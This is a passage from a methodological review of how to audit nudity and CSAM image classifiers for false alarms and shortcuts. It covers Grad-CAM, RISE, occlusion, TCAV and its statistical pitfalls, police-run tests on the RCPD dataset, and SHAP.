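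Suppose a photograph shows a woman's face, a sandwich and a hand, and each stays visible in half of the copies, independently of the others. If the filter outputs 0.8 whenever the face is visible and 0.1 otherwise, the face gets an importance of 0.8. The sandwich and the hand each get 0.45, although neither affects the score, because half of the copies that show them also show the face. RISE values are therefore meaningful only relative to each other.

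For NSFW-CNN, Leu and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps of pictures the model had wrongly flagged with very high scores. The maps centred on people eating, on hands and on women's faces. For CLIP-classifier, the RISE maps centred on the face in almost every picture. In one picture, a woman's face was the most influential region even though the man beside her showed much more skin. CLIP-distance relied less on faces. Unlike the other two models, it flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts with no people in them.

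NSFW-CNN and CLIP-distance both flagged people who were eating, but the maps show that NSFW-CNN responded to the mouth and face, and CLIP-distance mainly to the food. Error rates would not show this difference, and a developer would need different training pictures to correct each model. The first model by Gutfeter and colleagues made similar mistakes, so they may be common in models trained on sexual pictures.

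A heatmap shows which part of a picture the model reacted to, but not which feature of that part. A patch of colour over a woman's face could reflect her sex, age, expression or make-up. The maps also come from pictures that the models got wrong. If CLIP-classifier relies on faces just as much in the pictures it correctly clears, that reliance doesn't explain the errors.

### Finding the region that changes a decision

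A bright region on a heatmap isn't always decisive. Bethany, Seong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images*, wanted to cover only the harmful part of a picture, so that moderators could review the rest without seeing it. They needed to know which region the classifier's decision depended on, and their method finds it by trial:

1. Make a Grad-CAM map of the picture.
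2. Divide the picture into about 30 segments of similar colour and position.
3. Average the map within each segment and keep the highest few.
4. Black out every possible combination of those segments. Eight segments give 2⁸ = 256 versions.
5. Score each version and choose the one with the lowest cost.

The score to minimize is *p* + *m* + *b*, where *p* is the classifier's probability that the picture is unsafe, *m* is the share of the picture that is blacked out, and *b* is 1 if the classifier still flags the picture and 0 if it doesn't. The mask with the lowest score usually covers a small region whose removal changes the decision.

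On 151 pictures of self-harm, the method covered 11% of the picture on average and changed the decision in 87% of cases. Covering the brightest 20% of an ordinary Grad-CAM map changed it in only 63%. The comparison favours the new method because it picks its region by testing whether covering it changes the decision. Still, Grad-CAM often marked a region that was not enough to account for the decision, and the maps of NSFW-CNN may have the same limitation.

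An auditor could cover parts of a wrongly flagged photograph of a clothed adult eating lunch to see whether the decision depended on the mouth, the hand or the food. Covering combinations of regions is useful when either of two regions would be enough to trigger the flag, because covering only one would change nothing. A black patch is still an edit, and it makes the picture look unlike anything in the training data. Bethany and colleagues did not need a control for their purpose, but an auditor does, such as a patch of the same size over a part of the picture that should not matter.

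### Safe pictures chosen to be difficult

Most everyday photographs are easy for a filter to clear, so an average error rate over thousands of them can hide serious weaknesses. If 1% of a test set shows people in swimwear and the filter wrongly flags all of them, the overall false-alarm rate is still only about 1%. Some researchers therefore collect safe pictures that resemble the ones the filter is meant to block.

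Morais, Fidalgo and colleagues (2026) made two such collections in *Cribado de CSAM basado en visión artificial*, a paper from the University of León in Spain. Both are divided into pornography, easy safe pictures, and difficult safe pictures such as beach and swimming-pool scenes. The larger collection has 6,445 difficult pictures among 80,640, and the smaller has 3,854 among 17,343. A model proposed the labels, and the team then searched repeatedly for pictures it had misclassified and added those by hand. The collections therefore contain especially many pictures that were hard for that model, but different pictures may be hard for another model.

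In a preliminary test, a standard network reached 99.5% accuracy on a two-class set of pornography and other pictures, and 92.7% on the larger three-class collection. Three classes are harder to separate than two, but the average recall on the larger collection was only 77.8%, far below the accuracy, which suggests that the network did badly on the smallest class, the difficult safe pictures. It recognised only about 39% of them, assuming that the average weights each class equally, the network did equally well on the other two classes, and the test pictures had the same mix of classes as the collection.

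Morais and colleagues also built a screening system that combines a face detector, an age estimator and a pornography classifier. It flags a picture only if it finds both adult content and a face that looks under age. They ran it on four collections without CSAM, so every flag was a false alarm:

| Collection | Pictures | False alarms | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, for research on sexual expressions | 30,817 | 4 | 0.013% |
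| Faces, for detecting minors | 59,539 | 4 | 0.007% |
| Adult sexual activity | 150,646 | 452 | 0.300% |
| Adult pornography and other pictures | 2,220,330 | 2,103 | 0.095% |

The rates measure different mistakes. The system will flag a picture of adults having sex if it misjudges only their age. It will flag an ordinary portrait of a child if it misjudges only the sexual content, and the second row suggests that this error was very rare for close-up faces. It will flag an ordinary picture of an adult only if it misjudges both age and sexual content.

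Low false-alarm rates are useful only if the system also catches real cases, which this test could not measure. Morais and colleagues contradict themselves about their age threshold, saying in one place that they set it to limit false alarms and in another that they set it to avoid missing minors. When they inspected the errors, they found that the age estimator had taken some adults for minors, and that low resolution and large areas of bare skin made the pornography classifier more likely to raise a false alarm. This agrees with the suspicion about babies in nappies but does not test it, because they did not change the skin or the resolution while keeping the rest of the picture the same.

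### A larger set of children's pictures

A new dataset could improve the age comparison. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,000 labelled pictures with captions from Conceptual Captions, the same source as GCC. Two annotators judged whether each picture showed anyone who looked under 18, including people with hidden faces, small figures in the background, drawings and statues. They labelled 1,675 pictures as showing a child and 8,262 as not, and could not agree on 63.

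That is more than twice as many child pictures as Leu and colleagues had, and the age boundary is 18 instead of 15. Anyone repeating the audit would still need to label how much clothing each person wears, and should probably set aside the drawings and statues.

Kireev and colleagues used the pictures for a different purpose, to see how well existing tools find children:

| Method | Child pictures found | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
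|---|---|---|
| Language model reading only the caption | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Amazon's age estimates from faces | 64.1% | 5.1% |
| Either of the two | 75.3% | 8.2% |

Amazon's service found no face in 15.5% of the pictures of children. Many of the misses were caused by small faces, hidden faces and drawings. An audit that uses only portraits would exclude these cases, so it would make an age detector look better than it is.

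No published audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how often a CSAM classifier wrongly flags ordinary photographs of different groups of people. Outsiders could measure this on a commercial service, within limits.

### What scores alone can reveal

Deployed services usually give customers scores without explaining them. In Hive's published sample responses for its CSAM service, a harmless picture scores 0.00003 for CSAM, 0.0014 for pornography and 0.9986 for everything else. The response also names the reason for any flag, but it contains no heatmap or list of features.

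An outsider who can see only a classifier's outputs can still compare false-alarm rates between groups and measure paired score changes. They can also use RISE, which needs no access to the model's internal structure, according to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025). Grad-CAM does need that access, and so does the method by Bethany and colleagues, which starts from a Grad-CAM map. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) used only outputs to audit five commercial text-moderation services. It concluded that they rely heavily on words naming a group, such as "Muslims", so they flag harmless sentences containing those words and miss hateful ones without them.

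Changes in very small scores need careful interpretation. An edit that raises a CSAM score from 0.00003 to 0.0003 increases it tenfold but doesn't change the decision. This is a large effect on the log-odds scale, and if it were consistent over many pairs, it would show that the classifier responds to the feature. It wouldn't show whether the feature matters for pictures near the threshold, and harmless pictures rarely score near it.

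The service's image preprocessing can also affect the results. Hive removes black borders before scoring, so a mask that blackens one edge of a photograph might change the crop as well as hide a region. The vendor may also replace the model between sessions, which scoring a fixed set of pictures at the start of each session would reveal. Public access can also end. After The Guardian told Microsoft about its results, the page where anyone could upload a picture was replaced by one that required an account and some programming.

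### Whether someone may report a test picture

A test picture that a service wrongly flags could end up in a report to the authorities. *Briefly*, from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), explains that American platforms must report CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline when they become aware of it. NCMEC then tries to locate the users involved and passes the reports on, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*.

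*Streamline CSAM Reports with Moderation Dashboard's NCMEC Integration* describes how Hive's moderation dashboard shows a suspected picture as a link in a review feed and drafts a report that a moderator can send to NCMEC by clicking a button. Hive's documentation for the classifier itself does not mention reporting. Coop, an open-source review tool from ROOST, has three automatic routes and one manual route into its queue for NCMEC reports.

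A harmless photograph is not CSAM, so the reporting duty doesn't cover it, and a reviewer should notice if the classifier flags one by mistake. Such mistakes are harder to notice in region tests, where the tester submits many copies of one photograph with parts blacked out, because a picture of a child with a black patch over the body can look censored. It is safer to run these tests on pictures of adults or on a model that the tester runs locally.

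Before sending any child's picture to a commercial service, a tester should get the vendor's written agreement to the test and find out who reviews flagged pictures and who can file a report. The tester should also keep the originals and a log of every submission, because Hive permanently deletes pictures after converting them to embeddings and could not produce them later to clear up a mistake.

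## Tests with concept activation vectors

Edits and audits need only a classifier's output, but someone with access to the model can also examine its internal activations. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in these activations that separates examples of a concept, such as "beach", from other pictures. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) measures how often a small step in that direction would raise the score for a class. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced both in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

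TCAV requires the activations at an inner layer and the gradient of the class score with respect to them. Developers have both, and so do auditors if a vendor gives them the model. A customer who receives only scores cannot run the test. No published study appears to have applied TCAV to a CSAM or nudity classifier, so the evidence about the method comes from classifiers of everyday objects, birds, skin lesions and tissue slides.

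### From concept pictures to a score

1. Collect concept pictures and comparison pictures. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures from a search engine.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one chosen layer. Each picture *x* becomes a list of numbers, *a*(*x*).
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. Its boundary is flat, and the CAV *v* is the arrow of length 1 at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the concept's side.
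4. Take pictures of the class under study and calculate, for each one, how the class score would respond to a tiny step along the CAV.
5. Count the share of pictures for which the score would rise.
6. Repeat with new random comparison pictures, typically 500 times, and check whether the result differs consistently from chance.

Let *h* be the part of the network after the chosen layer, which turns activations into a class score. The sensitivity of picture *x* is

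S(*x*) = lim(ε→0) [ *h*(*a*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*(*x*)) ] / ε = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*

The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the class score rises with each activation. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. For a set of pictures *X*,

TCAV score = (number of pictures in *X* with S(*x*) > 0) / (number of pictures in *X*)

Real layers have thousands of activations, but this invented example uses two. If the CAV is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one picture is (0.5, −0.1), the sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.22. It is positive, so a small step towards the concept would raise the class score. If 41 of 50 pictures have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.82. A sensitivity of 0.0002 counts as much as one of 0.22, so the TCAV score doesn't measure how much the concept affects the class score.

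If the linear classifier in step 3 separates new concept pictures poorly from comparison pictures, the layer has not sufficiently learned the concept, as *FastCAV* (2025), a paper on faster ways to compute CAVs, explains. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects became easier in later ones. Good separation shows only that the information is present. A network could encode wallpaper perfectly and never use it, so the gradient is needed to test whether the concept affects the output.

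Step 6 is necessary because any two sets of pictures, even random ones, produce a CAV. Kim and colleagues use a t-test to check whether the scores from the repeated runs differ from 0.5.

### Results where the answer was known

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks for which they could independently check whether each relied on captions or pictures. They printed a caption on each picture of a zebra, cab or cucumber and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then ran the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV gave the picture the higher score. For cucumbers, networks trained with more wrong captions relied more on the picture, and the picture's TCAV score rose as well.

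The same experiment gives a reason to use TCAV alongside heatmaps. Fifty people looked at heatmaps from two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The heatmaps came from methods other than Grad-CAM and RISE, and a printed caption is a much cruder cue than a bedroom, so the comparison may overstate TCAV's advantage.

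Kim and colleagues examined a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The specialist they consulted said she would want the model to give that sign less weight. A child-safety developer whose classifier wrongly flags holiday pictures could use TCAV to test the concept "beach" in the same way.

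### Lawful concept sets

A CAV captures whatever distinguishes the two sets of pictures, regardless of the label the tester gives it. If the concept set shows clothed children and the comparison set is a random sample of web pictures, many without people, the direction will mostly represent "person". Kim and colleagues address this with a relative CAV, which separates two chosen concepts from each other. *E-TCAV* (2026) similarly defines "necktie" with pictures that do and don't contain one. For age, the natural contrast is between clothed children and clothed adults.

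| Concept | Concept pictures | Comparison pictures | What to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent age | Clothed children in everyday scenes | Clothed adults in the same kinds of scene | Setting, type of clothing, framing, image quality |
| Sexual content | Pornography whose performers clearly look adult, where lawful | Nude adults in non-sexual settings, with consent | Setting, amount of skin, image quality |
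| Bare skin | Consenting adults in swimsuits | The same adults in bathrobes | Everything else |
| Bathroom | Empty bathrooms | Empty kitchens | Light, framing |
| Beach | Empty beaches | Empty parks | Light, framing |
| Compression | Ordinary pictures, heavily compressed | The same pictures, lightly compressed | Everything else |

The classifier might rely on bathrooms, beaches or image compression instead of the intended concepts. If one of these gets a consistently high TCAV score, the classifier may have learned a shortcut. Comparing pornography with images of nude adults, instead of clothed ones, keeps the sexual-content direction from becoming a bare-skin direction. All the limits on adult material described earlier apply here, and no lawful set of images can define a direction for the missing combination.

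A poor choice of comparison pictures can make a CAV represent the wrong concept. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained a network to recognise melanoma and built CAVs for signs that dermatologists look for. With random skin pictures as the comparison set, the linear classifiers were only 50–65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the team instead used pictures in which an expert had marked the sign as absent. But opposites such as "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" then often had the most similar CAVs, probably because they shared a comparison set. Both CAVs seem to have represented something like "vascular structures are present". Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs could support a meaningful TCAV score.

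The same thing could happen here if a tester compared clothed children with empty rooms, and then clothed adults with the same empty rooms. Checking the similarity of the two CAVs would expose the problem. For unit vectors, the dot product is enough to measure similarity, with 1 meaning the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. A tester would expect "child" and "adult" to point away from each other.

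Thirty pictures is probably too few for concepts as subtle as age. Nicolson and colleagues used 70 per concept. Pfau, Young and colleagues (*Robust Semantic Interpretability*, 2021) used 100 to 300 and advise drawing equally from each class. Testers should also control where the pictures come from, because Brown and Kvinge (*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, 2022) found that tampering with the concept pictures can change TCAV's results.

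### The class whose pictures a tester may not hold

Step 4 requires pictures of the class under study, and TCAV averages over them because the gradient usually differs from picture to picture. For a CSAM score, an outside tester may not hold these pictures.

How much this matters depends on the classifier's last stage. Some systems put a linear classifier on top of an embedding, so the class score is *w* · *a* + *b*, where *w* is a fixed list of weights, and the gradient is *w* for every picture. Pfau and colleagues point out that a fixed step then has the same effect on the score whatever the input. The TCAV score at the embedding is therefore 0 or 1 (unless the sensitivity is exactly zero), and a tester could calculate it from any photograph, without the missing pictures. But the size of *w* · *v* is more informative than its sign. The system by Ernesto and colleagues ends in decision trees,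 whose output moves in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and TCAV can't give a useful score.

Most single networks fall between these cases. Suppose a classifier works as intended. It has separate internal measures of youth and sexual content, and its CSAM score is the lower of the two.

| Pictures | Youth | Sexual content | TCAV score for age | TCAV score for sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
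| Clothed children | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adult pornography | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Target class | High | High | Depends on which measure is lower in each picture | Depends on the same |

Age is half of this classifier's rule, but a tester who had only pictures of clothed children would conclude that the classifier ignores it. The youth measure is already high in those pictures, so raising it further changes nothing.

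Testers can avoid the problem by using lawful pictures near the decision boundary, meaning the harmless ones with the highest CSAM scores. Brown and Kvinge do something similar when they average over pictures that the model assigns to the class, which would include a wrongly flagged holiday photograph. Kim and colleagues instead use pictures whose true label is that class. Testing on harmless pictures usefully explains false alarms, but it may not describe how the classifier recognises real abuse images. Harmless pictures near the boundary are also scarce, and they aren't a random sample. If most of them show adults in swimwear, the TCAV score mostly describes how the classifier treats such pictures. Testers should report each group of pictures separately, because pooling the first two rows of the table would give 0.5 for both concepts and hide the differences between the groups.

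Alternatively, an authorised custodian, such as a police force or hotline that may lawfully hold CSAM, can run the test. The tester builds the CAVs from lawful pictures and sends them with a script, and the custodian returns the counts. The gradient doesn't depend on the CAV, so the custodian can compute it once per picture and then test any number of concepts by multiplying it by each CAV. The calculation changes no pixels, so nobody has to edit an illegal picture.

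This route uses the right class but leaves the tester little ability to investigate. If 9 of 50 pictures have a negative sensitivity, the tester can't look at them to find out why, or check their labels. Other researchers can't repeat the work without the custodian's help. The results also depend on the custodian's definition of CSAM, such as RCPD's lower age limit. The vendor must also hand over a model with usable gradients, and a company that sells access only to scores may refuse.

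The lawful run is the sensible place to start, since mistakes there are easy to correct. The tester can use it to choose the layers, concepts and number of runs before asking a custodian for time.

### Layers, correlated concepts and position

A CAV can mislead even with the right pictures. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and Elements, a collection of computer-drawn shapes in which they controlled how colour, shape and texture were combined.

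CAVs for the same concept can give opposite answers at different layers. In Elements, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the score of one class at one layer and lower it at the next, although the linear classifiers were more than 93% accurate at both. To measure how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues calculated

agreement = | 2 × (share of layers whose TCAV score exceeds that of random CAVs − 0.5) |

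The score is 1 when all layers point the same way and 0 when they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ImageNet, so layers usually agree. But 23% of the scores for Elements and 14% of those for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. Two testers who each pick a different layer could therefore report opposite results. They can avoid this by testing several layers and reporting the results for all of them.

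Correlated concepts are a greater worry for child safety. Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on shapes in which colour and shape were independent, and another on shapes in which only triangles could be red. The class was "striped triangles", so colour was irrelevant. In the first network, only "striped" and "triangle" had consistently high TCAV scores. In the second, "red" did too. That network classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used redness. Redness could still have had a small influence, but more likely the "red" direction partly represented "triangle". *ICON decomposition* (2026), which proposes another way of auditing for shortcuts, lists this and instability as the two basic problems with CAV scores.

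Bedrooms and sexual content may go together in a CSAM classifier's training data in much the same way. In an invented layer with two activations, let the sexual-content CAV be (1, 0), the bedroom CAV (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient (1, 0). The classifier responds only to sexual content, yet its sensitivity to the bedroom concept is 0.6. Subtracting the part of the bedroom CAV that lies along the sexual-content CAV leaves (0, 0.8), and the sensitivity falls to zero. This check is useful, but it assigns everything the two concepts share to sexual content, so it will miss any use the network makes of bedrooms through that shared part.

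A CAV can also encode position. When Nicolson and colleagues built the "striped" concept from pictures with stripes only on the left, the CAV had large entries for the left side of the picture and almost none for the right. In a picture set for age, children may well be smaller and lower in the frame than adults, so the "child" direction could partly represent "small figure near the bottom". Matching the framing of the child and adult pictures prevents this. Adding mirrored copies removes a left-right bias, and in the melanoma study, randomly flipping the pictures made the CAVs for dark borders, dark corners and rulers more accurate.

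### Random variation

Each run draws new comparison pictures and so gives a slightly different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that under mild conditions the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random comparison pictures. Experiments on images, text and tables, with *N* from 10 to 300, confirmed this.

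The TCAV score often doesn't stabilize in the same way. Some pictures have a sensitivity so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV switches it from positive to negative, which changes how they are counted. Adding comparison pictures makes the change in the CAV smaller but can't prevent the switch. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend averaging the scores of several runs, each with a modest number of comparison pictures, because the variance of the average falls as the number of runs increases.

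They also found that a simpler CAV, computed by subtracting the average activation of the comparison pictures from that of the concept pictures, was the most stable for a given amount of computation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* cites experiments in which a related type, the pattern CAV, captured the direction of a shortcut better than the usual linear classifier did on noisy data.

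Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, propose to change the count itself. Instead of scoring each picture 0 or 1, they give it a value in between that reflects how certain its sign is. Let τ be the standard deviation of a picture's sensitivity that comes from uncertainty about the CAV, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The new score is

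α-TCAV score = average of Φ(κ × S(*x*)/τ)

The constant κ sets how sharply the value moves from 0 to 1, and a very large κ reproduces the ordinary count. With κ = 1, each picture's value is the estimated probability that its true sensitivity is positive. With κ = 1/√(*s* − 1), the expected score matches the average of *s* separate runs, but the method has no more variance and requires computing only one CAV.

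Take three invented pictures with τ = 0.2 and κ = 1:

| Sensitivity | Ordinary count | Smooth value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.52 |
| −0.30 | 0 | 0.07 |
| **Score** | **0.67** | **0.48** |

If a new sample of comparison pictures moves the middle sensitivity from 0.01 to −0.01, the ordinary score drops to 0.33, while the smooth score drops only to 0.47.

Schnoor and colleagues therefore advise using all available pictures for a single CAV, while Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging over runs. The advice differs because a single well-estimated CAV suits the smooth score and averaging suits the ordinary count. The guarantees for α-TCAV assume normally distributed sensitivities, and the method addresses only random variation. If the bedroom CAV also encodes sexual content, the α-TCAV score will vary less but will be just as misleading.

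### False positives

The t-test in step 6 protects less well against false positives than it appears to. Pfau and colleagues tried it on concepts and classes that should be unrelated, such as colours for aprons and textures for great white sharks. The concept came out significant at every layer they tested, a false positive rate of 100%. A test that always gives a positive result is of little use, even though the network might in fact use colour to recognise aprons.

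Suppose 500 runs give an average TCAV score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors from 0.5. A t-test would find this difference highly significant, although a score of 0.52 is practically neutral. The runs also share the same concept pictures, so they are not independent.

Pfau and colleagues use a permutation test instead. They shuffle the labels that say which pictures belong to which concept, fit a new CAV to the shuffled labels, and repeat this 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose score is at least as extreme as the real CAV's. Combined with their own sensitivity measure and a correction for multiple testing, the permutation test brought the false positive rate to zero. Before that correction, the permutation test alone lowered TCAV's false positive rate for sharks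 only from 100% to 60%, so the sensitivity measure mattered too. A tester of a child-safety classifier should include a concept that ought to be irrelevant, such as bicycles, and distrust the whole analysis if that concept comes out significant.

### When a CAV and an edited picture disagree

TCAV and edits measure different things. An edit changes pixels, and the whole network processes the result. TCAV measures how the score responds to an infinitely small step in the activations of a middle layer, always in the same direction. The score may respond quite differently to a large step. For example, if a step of size *u* changes the score by *u*² − 0.1*u*, the score falls at first, so TCAV counts the picture as negative, but a full step of *u* = 1 raises the score by 0.9.

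Pfau and colleagues measured the difference on microscope pictures of lymph nodes. They raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue in the training data, so that a network could use contrast as a shortcut. Then they changed the contrast of test pictures by 3% and recorded how much each prediction moved. They compared this with two predictions from inside the network: TCAV's sensitivity, and the change in output after a finite step of length *c* along the CAV,

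*p*(*a*(*x*) + *cv*) − *p*(*a*(*x*))

where *p* is the class probability. To see whether each method ranked the pictures correctly, they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none and −1 for a reversed order. The finite step reached 0.85 and TCAV −0.09, no better than chance.

That comparison puts TCAV at some disadvantage, because Kim and colleagues designed it to describe whole classes, not single pictures. The result also seems to come from an early layer. At three later layers, TCAV ordered 68–70% of picture pairs correctly and the finite step ordered 83–91% correctly, where chance is 50%. The finite step is still the better choice, and since it needs no gradient, it should also work on systems that end in decision trees.

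A tester who has run controlled edits, such as the face swaps described earlier, can look for the cause of a disagreement:

| TCAV | Controlled edit | Likely explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | Paired score hardly changes | The CAV has absorbed a correlated concept; the edit was too weak | Compare the CAV with those of rival concepts; ask people whether they notice the edit |
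| Near 0.5 | Paired score rises | The response is not linear; the network has no single direction for the concept | Take a finite step; test other layers |
| Low score | Paired score rises | The response reverses with distance; layers disagree | Take steps of several sizes; test other layers |

Edited pairs can also show whether a CAV could have represented the concept. For each pair, the tester subtracts the control's activations from those of the edited picture. If the differences point in roughly the same direction, that direction represents the edit well, and the CAV should resemble it. Pfau and colleagues did this for contrast and for textures on clothing. At the last layer they tested, a single direction reproduced the contrast changes with 84% accuracy, but the texture changes with only 44%. It is therefore unsurprising if TCAV and the edit give different results for a concept like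 those textures.

If the edit was clean and its control adequate, its result should take precedence over the TCAV score for the edited pictures, because it measures how the classifier responds to them. A high TCAV score alone is a reason to make the corresponding edit next, but it shouldn't count as a finding that the classifier uses the concept.

The two tests may also disagree because they use different pictures. A custodian might find a high TCAV score for age on abuse images, while a tester finds that editing age barely changes the CSAM score of clothed adults. Both results would be correct for the invented classifier that takes the lower of its two measures. Running TCAV on the tester's edited pictures would show whether the disagreement came from the method or the pictures.

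## Tests on abuse images held by the police

A police force can show a classifier the missing combination, which an outside tester can't do. The custodian-run tests suggested above for TCAV have a precedent in Brazil, where the Federal Police run other people's classifiers on RCPD. One of the resulting studies also measured which features its classifier relied on.

### How the arrangement works

*CSA-Graphs* (Caetano, Laranjeira and colleagues, 2026) describes how these tests are run. Researchers send code or a ready-to-run model to the police, authorised staff run it on police computers, and the researchers get back only the results. They never see any of the images, including those their model got wrong.

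In the 2022 study by Laranjeira and colleagues, a police officer who took part in the research handled all the pictures. The officer made random checks to confirm that measurements were valid and belonged to the right pictures, since nobody else could have noticed a mix-up. Only aggregate statistics left the police servers. The team also withheld the feature vectors, the lists of numbers that networks compute for each picture, because someone might use them to generate new abuse images.

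A model trained on CSAM also has to stay with the police. Ernesto and colleagues warn of model inversion, an attack that recovers information about the training images from a model's parameters. In their system, this restriction applies only to the final XGBoost classifier.

Most studies of this kind are hard to compare because they use different datasets. Caetano and colleagues list 13 datasets that contain real CSAM, and 11 of them appear in only one study each. RCPD appears in seven studies because its creators published a police contact and technical details so that other teams could submit their own code.

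### What RCPD contains

| Group | Pictures |
|---|---|
| CSAM | 836 |
| Adult pornography | 286 |
| Harmless pictures of people, about 400 of them with children | 508 |
| Pictures without people | 508 |
| **Total** | **2,138** |

Some papers give counts that differ by one. Forensic specialists drew boxes around people, faces and exposed body parts, and labelled each person's apparent age, gender and degree of nudity. Whether a picture is CSAM follows by rule from the nudity and age labels, with the age cut-off at 13, rather than from a separate judgement by the specialists.

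Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Perception for Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, call this definition objective but limited. Brazilian law also protects adolescents, so a sexual picture of a 15-year-old would be illegal but still count as "not CSAM" in the benchmark. Forensic experts add that abuse images need not contain nudity. The rule also ignores context, so if RCPD held a family's bath photograph of a naked toddler, the rule would label it CSAM. A classifier can therefore do well on RCPD without learning to tell harmless nudity from abuse, the distinction that matters for the photographs of undressed babies in the audits above.

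### Seven models feeding one classifier

Ernesto and colleagues trained their XGBoost classifier on two versions of the proxy models' output: the full set of numbers for each picture (the original features) and the compressed set (the reduced features).

In cross-validation, the software divides the pictures into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on every part. With all seven models, balanced accuracy averaged 89.9% on the original features and 90.0% on the reduced ones.

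The team also set aside a fifth of RCPD as a fixed test set, which the police have added to the dataset so that later studies can use the same split. The team compared all 127 combinations of the seven models on the remaining pictures. The best combination used six models and the reduced features. It reached 91.9% on the validation pictures used to choose it and 87.0% on the held-out test set. Some drop was likely, because the best of 127 results is usually due partly to luck. The paper's abstract gives the 91.9%, but 87.0% is the better estimate of how this combination does on new pictures.

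Even that figure is rough, because the test set has about 428 pictures, of which about 167 are CSAM, and chance alone could move the result by about three percentage points either way. DINO, a general image network that the team tried in place of the proxy models, scored 86.1% on the same test set, a difference too small to show which is better. Cross-validation gives firmer support for the proxy models, which beat DINO by 1.9 to 4.9 points in all five rounds when using the reduced features.

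All these figures may also be somewhat too high because seized collections often contain many pictures of the same child or from the same session. If some are in the training set and others are in the test set, a classifier can score well by recognising the child or the room. Ernesto and colleagues balanced their split by CSAM label, but they don't describe keeping each child's pictures in the same set.

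### How far nudity alone would get

A score of 90% looks like success at recognising both age and sexual content. But some very simple rules would also do well on RCPD if a program could apply them without error:

| Rule | CSAM caught | Other pictures cleared | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every picture with a person | 836 of 836 | 508 of 1,302 | 69.5% |
| Flag every picture with a child | 836 of 836 | about 902 of 1,302 | about 85% |
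| Flag every picture with nudity or sexual activity | 836 of 836 | 1,016 of 1,302 | 89.0% |
| Flag every picture with both a child and nudity or sexual activity | 836 of 836 | 1,302 of 1,302 | 100% |

The third rule is the age-blind model described earlier. It scores 89.0%, one point below the full system's cross-validated score. Perfect knowledge of age could raise the rule's score by at most 11 points, so the headline score barely measures how well the system judges age.

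The calculation assumes that none of the 1,016 remaining pictures contains nudity. RCPD has a separate "semi-nude" label, which doesn't count towards CSAM, so some of the harmless pictures of people may show a lot of skin. If a detector also flagged 100 of those, its balanced accuracy would fall to 85.2%. This could easily happen with the nudity model that Ernesto and colleagues used, because its developers describe it as restrictive and it reacts to cleavage.

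The system would also raise fewer false alarms than the perfect nudity rule, a difference that balanced accuracy does not show. In cross-validation on the reduced features, the system caught 87.5% of the CSAM. With a balanced accuracy of 90.0%, it must have cleared about 92.5% of the other pictures. Scaled to the whole of RCPD, that is about 98 false alarms, against 286 for the nudity rule. Even if all 98 were adult pornography, the system would have cleared about two-thirds of the pictures in that category, so something in the features evidently separates them from CSAM.

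The system may be separating adult pornography from CSAM by age, but it could also be using lighting, camera quality, furniture or pose if the adult pornography came from different sources. Ernesto and colleagues don't report false alarms by type of picture. Counting them separately for the 286 pictures would require no new experiment, and would show more about whether a system can tell adults from children than a one-point gain in overall accuracy would. Comparing adult pornography with CSAM that has similar settings and image quality would then help rule out the other explanations.

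### SHAP values

Ernesto and colleagues used SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a method that divides a model's output for one picture among its input features. It borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among the players. The software considers every order in which the features could become known, records how much each one changes the output when it arrives, and averages the changes. For feature *i* out of *m*,

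φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features other than *i*. |*S*| is the number of features in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only those features are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

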